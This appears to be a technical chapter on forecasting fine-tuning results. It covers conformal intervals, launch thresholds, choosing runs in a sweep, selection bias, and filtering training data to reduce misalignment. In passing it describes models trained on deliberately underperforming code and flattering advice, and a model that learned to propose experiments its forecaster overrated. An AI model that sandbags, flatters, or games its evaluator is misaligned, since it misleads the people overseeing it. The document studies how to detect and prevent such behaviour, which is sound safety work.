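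If a forecaster gives only a single number, its past errors can be used to estimate an interval around that number. Luo and colleagues call TuneAhead's forecasts tightly calibrated because 95.1% of them were within 3 points of the actual score, though that figure measures accuracy. If the errors followed a bell curve with a typical error of 1.47 points, 50%, 83% and 96% of forecasts would be within 1, 2 and 3 points. The actual figures were close to these, at 50.0%, 82.5% and 95.1%, so an interval of ±2.4 points should contain the score of about 90% of similar runs.

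The bell curve doesn't fit the errors in TuneAhead's forecasts on Llama-3-8B, where the typical error was 5.02 points. It would put 16%, 31% and 45% of forecasts within 1, 2 and 3 points, but the actual shares were 36.0%, 55.8% and 73.3%. Most forecasts were much closer than the typical error suggests, and a few must have been very far off. The bell curve's 90% interval of ±8.3 points would be needlessly wide for most of these runs and might not contain 90% of them.

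Conformal prediction avoids having to assume a shape for the errors. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Set aside $n$ completed runs that the forecaster didn't learn from.
2. Forecast each one, and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval, take the error at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. Add and subtract that error from the next forecast.

With 19 completed runs, the 18th smallest error sets how far the interval extends on either side of the forecast. If that error is 3.4 points and the forecast for the next run is 62, the interval runs from 58.6 to 65.4.

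The next run's error brings the total to 20. If that run is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the smallest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This works for any forecaster, although a bad one will produce wide intervals. The method needs at least nine completed runs. With fewer, the required rank is beyond the largest error, so no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

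The simple version gives every run an interval of the same width. If the forecaster gives wider intervals for less certain predictions, the developer can preserve those differences by dividing each error by half the width of its stated interval before sorting. If the value at the required position is 1.8, the developer makes every future interval 1.8 times as wide. This would be a natural correction for intervals that are consistently too narrow, as FT-PFN's were.

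### When past runs don't represent the next one

The conformal guarantee assumes that the past runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. A new base model breaks this assumption. Switching from LoRA to full-parameter fine-tuning, changing the range of learning rates, or using a dataset from a new source can also break it.

In the TuneAhead results, an interval of ±3 points contained 95.1% of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but would have contained only 73.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 74.6% for Qwen2-0.5B. Coverage for those two models would have been this low even though each predictor had learned from runs of the same model.

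To prepare for a new model, a developer could forecast each past model's results using only the runs of the others. The errors would reflect the difficulty of moving to an unfamiliar model. But five past models give only five independent examples of that difficulty, however many runs each model has. With one run per model, an interval set by the largest of the five errors has a 5/6, or 83%, chance of containing the sixth model's result if that model resembles the others, and no interval from five models can guarantee 90%.

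If a developer completes only the runs with high forecasts, the forecast errors on those runs may not represent the errors on the rest. Completing a few runs chosen at random gives a sample without this selection bias.

Even when the runs are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average across them. If three-quarters of the runs use clean data, 90% intervals might contain the result for every run on clean data but for only 60% of runs on noisy data. A developer who knows that the next run will use noisy data should calculate its interval from past runs on noisy data, if there are enough of them.

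### How many completed runs are enough

With 40 completed runs, the coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{40}} = 0.047$$

or about 5 percentage points. A developer who finds that 35 of the 40 results were inside their intervals, a coverage of 87.5%, has no good reason to think that anything is wrong.

The test can also miss seriously poor coverage. Suppose the developer distrusts the intervals if seven or more results fall outside them. This rule would reject intervals with a true coverage of 90% about 10% of the time and accept intervals with a true coverage of only 80% about 29% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the coverage estimate to 2 percentage points takes 225 runs, and reducing it to 1 point takes 900.

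Conformal intervals don't remove this uncertainty. Their 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of past runs the developer might have had. For any particular set of 40 runs, the true coverage on future runs typically differs from 90% by about 5 points.

All these figures depend on the runs being independent. If the 40 runs use only eight datasets, they may provide an amount of evidence about new datasets closer to that from eight independent runs than from 40. A developer with a fixed testing budget will therefore usually learn more from one run on each of many datasets than from many runs on a few, though some repeats are still needed to measure seed noise.

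## Deciding whether to launch the full run

The decision to launch the full run depends on how accurate the forecast is, what the run costs, what a good model would be worth and how much damage a harmful one could do. A forecast that is accurate enough to justify cancelling hopeless runs can still be far too weak to show that a dataset is safe.

### The launch rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the run succeeds, $V$ the value of a success compared with keeping the current model, and $C$ the cost of the run and its evaluation. Launching gains $pV - C$ on average, and not launching gains nothing, so the developer should launch when

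$$p > \frac{C}{V}$$

If a successful run is worth five times what it costs, any probability of success above 20% justifies launching. Paying for a forecast makes sense only if it could move the estimated probability from one side of 20% to the other. A developer whose past runs succeeded 90% of the time would need a very pessimistic forecast to justify canceling the next one.

Many forecasters give a score and not a probability. If success means scoring above $\tau$, and the forecast's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the rule becomes

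$$\text{forecast} > \tau - \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{C}{V}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\tau = 55$, an error of 1.47 points and a success worth ten times the run, the developer should launch at any forecast above 53.1. The simpler policy of launching only when the forecast is above 55 is right if a success is worth exactly twice the run.

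### TuneAhead's thresholds

TuneAhead, which predicts outcomes from dataset descriptors and a 100-step probe run, uses the simpler policy. Luo and colleagues report what it would have done on their held-out runs under five definitions of success. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Success means scoring above | Runs that succeed | Runs launched | Compute saved | Successes kept | Launched runs that succeed |
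|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 51.6% | 96.0% | 97% |
| 55% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 58.4% | 94.5% | about 100% |
| 60% | 30.3% | 27.6% | 67.4% | 91.3% | about 100% |
| 65% | 19.1% | 17.7% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 95% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 28% |

The saving already subtracts the probes' compute, about 5% of a full run per candidate. Launching every candidate would gain $0.382V - C$ per candidate on average. Screening at the 55% threshold gains $0.361V - 0.416C$, because it misses a few successes but uses only 41.6% of the compute. Screening is better unless a success is worth more than about 28 full runs. If the developer needs only one good model, the missed successes matter even less.

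At the 70% threshold, most of the launched runs fail. TuneAhead launches three times as many runs as actually succeed, although at every other threshold it launches slightly too few. It seems to overrate runs that end just below 70%, but the figures are rough because only about 11 of the 370 held-out runs scored above that level. Screening can still be worthwhile, because a launched run succeeds almost ten times as often as a random candidate. A success has to be worth at least six runs to justify screening, compared with 34 to justify launching every candidate.

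These savings depend on having many bad candidates to reject. In the team's example with a pool of ten runs, the saving was only about 37%. The table also excludes the compute used for the completed runs that the predictor learned from. At the 55% threshold, a predictor built from 400 runs would have to screen about 685 candidates to save as much compute as those runs used.

### Choosing which runs in a sweep to continue

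A developer who has already started several runs can forecast all of them and continue only the most promising. Zhao and colleagues simulated this on past sweeps. Every run received 20% of its planned training, and then the policy finished only the $m$ runs with the best forecasts out of $n$. If all the runs cost the same, this takes a share of the full budget equal to

$$0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{m}{n}$$

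They tested this on six pre-training sweeps from Marin and four from DCLM, both open projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, continuing one run per sweep was enough to come within 1% of the best final loss on average, measured as a share of the sweep's range of final losses. In a sweep with final losses from 3.00 to 3.20, 1% would be 0.002. Continuing the runs that led at the 20% mark met the same target only with a quarter of the Marin runs or half of the DCLM runs. Compared with that method, the forecasts saved 33.5% of the budget on Marin and 42.6% on DCLM.

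The evidence for these savings is thin. The estimates come from ten sweeps analyzed after the fact, and no forecaster did significantly better than keeping the runs that were already leading. Accurate forecasts of the curves did not guarantee good choices either. Claude Opus 5 forecast the Marin curves slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did (skill 0.80 against 0.75), but the single run it kept in each sweep ended an average of 19% of the range away from the best.

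On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the forecasts did not improve on keeping the leaders. In the largest group of fine-tuning sweeps, the leader at 20% already met the 1% target, so a forecaster could only match it or do worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's choice there was about 3% of the range away from the best.

Comparing the leading run directly with each challenger, instead of forecasting every run separately, may avoid some of these mistakes. In a follow-up, Zhao's team tested both methods with GPT-5.6 Sol at three points in each of 24 pre-training and fine-tuning sweeps. In 51 of the 72 cases, the leader was already the eventual winner. Separate forecasts wrongly replaced it in 20 of those 51 cases, while direct comparison did so in four. Direct comparison also reduced the average gap between the chosen run and the best one from 5.0% to 3.3% of the range, but the improvement was not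 statistically significant. A sensible default for fine-tuning is to keep the leader unless the forecast gives a specific reason to expect another run to overtake it.

When runs are too close to separate, it can be better to train them longer before choosing. In a controlled sweep of twelve small models, the team decided in advance how to pick three runs to keep. If the predicted gap between the third and fourth runs was smaller than the variation between random seeds, all twelve continued to the halfway point. When the team applied this rule to the current losses, the gap was always small enough to delay the choice, and the best run was always kept. This used 62.5% of the full budget, compared with 40% for choosing at the 20% mark.

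### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

The candidate with the best forecast usually does worse than its forecast, because choosing the highest score favours candidates that the proxy happens to overrate as well as good ones.

If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, a candidate whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected outcome $\rho z$ standard deviations above average. The best of 20 random candidates scores about 1.87 standard deviations above average, but with a correlation of 0.7, its expected outcome is only 0.7 × 1.87, or about 1.3 standard deviations above average. Choosing the best of 100 would raise the expected outcome only to about 1.8.

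The shortfall can be larger when the score is in the same units as the outcome. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the best candidate's expected gain over the average candidate is

$$\text{true gain} = h^2 \times \text{measured gain}$$

where the reliability $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If a score is the true outcome plus independent noise, its reliability is the square of the correlation, which is 0.49 here. Take 20 candidates whose true results have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 5.3 points above average, but that candidate's true result will be only about 2.6 points above average.

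Accepting only changes that appear to help also tends to make their effects look better than they are. Suppose a change truly lowers the score by 1 point, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will appear helpful about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 points on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a point.

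*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit on this kind of overstatement. If each of $K$ readings has bell-curve noise with standard deviation $s$, the best reading overstates its candidate's true value by at most $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$ on average. In the example with 20 candidates, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the limit is 5.0 points, and the actual overstatement is 2.7. The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise, so averaging four independent readings of each candidate halves both the noise and the limit. Repeating a forecast doesn't reduce errors that recur every time, such as those caused by a forecaster's mistaken belief about a training method.

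Correcting an inflated estimate is a separate problem from choosing the right candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies experiments with two treatments, points out that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. Shrinking every score towards the average by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so the developer would pick the same candidate. But the correction can change whether that candidate is worth launching. If a run is worth launching only when the result is at least 4 points above average, the candidate with a measured gain of 5.3 appears to qualify, but its corrected gain of 2.6 is too small.

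All these calculations assume that the proxy's accuracy stays the same. That accuracy can collapse if someone repeatedly revises candidates to raise their forecasts, as happened when a model learned to propose experiments that its forecaster overrated.

### Adding the risk of harm

A run can also produce a model that does damage. Let $q$ be the probability that training creates a harmful behaviour, $d$ the probability that tests of the finished model catch it, and $H$ the cost of releasing the model if they don't. If $p$ now counts only successful runs without the harmful behaviour, the developer should launch when

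$$pV > C + q(1-d)H$$

For example, a run might have a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of producing a harmful model. A success is worth 5 times the cost of the run, and an undetected harmful model does damage worth 500 times that cost. If the tests catch 90% of harmful models, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.1 × 500 = 2.5 times the cost of the run. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times the cost, which only offsets the harm and leaves the cost of the run uncovered. The developer could make the launch worthwhile by lowering the chance of a harmful model below 3%, or by improving the tests to catch more than 94% of harmful models.

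A developer might also rely on the forecast and skip the tests. If testing is half the cost of the run, skipping it saves 0.5 runs but adds an expected harm of $qdH$, or $450q$. Skipping the tests therefore makes sense only if the risk $q$ is below about 0.11%.

No forecast described so far comes close to establishing that. The best forecaster from Chen and colleagues had an AUROC of about 0.80 on questions where the failure emerged 22% of the time. If its scores for the two outcomes followed bell curves with equal spread, about 4% of the cases in the lowest-scoring quarter would still be failures, nearly forty times the acceptable risk in the example. A dataset would also have to pass for every failure mode that matters, and for failures nobody has listed.

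The same forecaster could save a lot of compute if a failure only meant a wasted run. Under the same assumptions, cancelling the quarter of runs it rates riskiest would avoid about 57% of the failures, and roughly half of the cancelled runs would have failed. The mistakes would be tolerable because each would at most waste a run or cancel one that would have succeeded.

Showing that a forecaster can identify safe datasets would also take many completed runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of cleared runs are harmful, a developer would need about 3,000 independent cleared runs, none of them harmful. Chen and colleagues' test questions came from 27 runs. Luo's team warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter because it doesn't assess safety.

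### Filtering data with the forecasts

A developer who gets a worrying forecast may prefer to repair the dataset. Chen and colleagues tested an automated way to do this. A language model summarises the patterns in the data and forecasts the risk of each failure mode. If a risk is higher than it would be for harmless data, a classifier with the forecast in its prompt removes the examples that show the behaviour. The cycle repeats until every forecast risk is down to the level for harmless data.

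The classifier's first test mixture was half harmless examples, a quarter flattering business advice and a quarter coding answers that deliberately underperformed. Adding the forecasts raised the share of underperforming answers it caught from 2% to 21%, its best result. With a more neutral prompt and no forecasts, it caught 9%, so wording explained part of the gain.

The team then filtered 1,000 real conversations from UltraChat that had passed OpenAI's content moderation, fine-tuned models on the filtered data, and measured how much training raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers. On all four models in the main comparison, the rate rose less with forecast-based filtering than with no filtering. The forecast-based filter removed 244 conversations, so the team also tried removing 244 at random. The table gives the increase in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes,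 for the models that had both tests.

| Model | No filtering | Filtered with forecasts | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

On GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than the filter, and a second set of conversations chosen with the forecasts gave the same ranking. The benefits were also small, and only the 1.13-point reduction on Qwen3.5-4B clearly exceeded the half-point change the team considers negligible. It is hard to see why removing random conversations would double the effect on that model, so some of the differences may come from variation between training runs.

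The filter had more to remove when the team replaced 100 of the conversations with flattering business advice. It then reduced the increase by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron, and both reductions were statistically significant.

The results were less encouraging in open-ended conversations. The team used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. One language model converses with the target for up to 30 turns, and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The two fine-tuned versions' averages are statistically indistinguishable. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

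This is a weak test of the filter, because even the unfiltered data did not clearly make GPT-4.1 more concerning than before training. But it gives no reason to treat a better multiple-choice result as proof of safer behaviour. A low forecast after filtering is also weak evidence of safer behaviour, because the filtering continues until the forecast is low.

### A staged procedure

If two checks reject candidates independently, the developer saves money by first running the one with the lower cost per rejection. This is $c/r$, where $c$ is the cost of the check and $r$ is the share of candidates it rejects. Reading the data might cost 0.2% as much as a full run and reject 10% of candidates, which is 2% of a run per rejection. A probe that costs 5% and rejects 60% comes to about 8%, so it should come later. Before running any checks, the developer should write down the definition of success,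 the harmful behaviours to test for, and the values of $C$, $V$ and $H$.

1. **Try prompting.** Test the untrained model with good instructions and a few worked examples. Stop if it already meets the target, or if the largest plausible gain from fine-tuning wouldn't cover the cost.
2. **Check the data.** Look for duplicates and wrong labels, have a language model read a sample, and measure the projection difference if the model's activations are available. Stop if the data contain a serious flaw or the forecast risk is too high for the launch rule. After repairing the data, check them with a method that played no part in the repair.
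3. **Train a small model.** Use the planned data and a model from the same family, with a learning rate suited to it. Stop if the model develops a harmful behaviour that doesn't appear after training on harmless data. Poor task performance is a reason to stop only if it persists at several learning rates.
4. **Probe the target model.** Start training with the planned settings. Stop if the forecast score, corrected for selection, is below the launch threshold. If the leading candidates differ by less than the seed noise, continue them for longer before choosing.
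5. **Complete the run.** Save checkpoints and test them for both task performance and misbehaviour. Stop if training collapses, or if misbehaviour rises beyond what harmless fine-tuning causes.
6. **Evaluate the finished model.** Test the intended task, earlier abilities and behaviour in open conversation. Stop the release if any result is outside the limits set at the start.

Strict limits at every stage would reject too many good candidates. If each of the first four stages keeps 95% of them and the errors are independent, only 81% reach the full run. The early stages should therefore reject a candidate for poor performance only when the failure is clear. If a test at any stage finds signs of serious harm, the process should stop until the developer understands the result, and later tests for harm should always run even if earlier ones found nothing.

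The final evaluation is still necessary because each earlier stage can miss harms. Reading the data can miss subliminal learning, a small model may not show a behaviour that a larger one does, and a probe ends too early to detect misalignment that appears late in training. Only the finished model combines the planned data, settings and length of training. The final evaluation can miss harms too. It should include long conversations as well as short questions, because the Petri results differed between 10-turn and 30-turn conversations.
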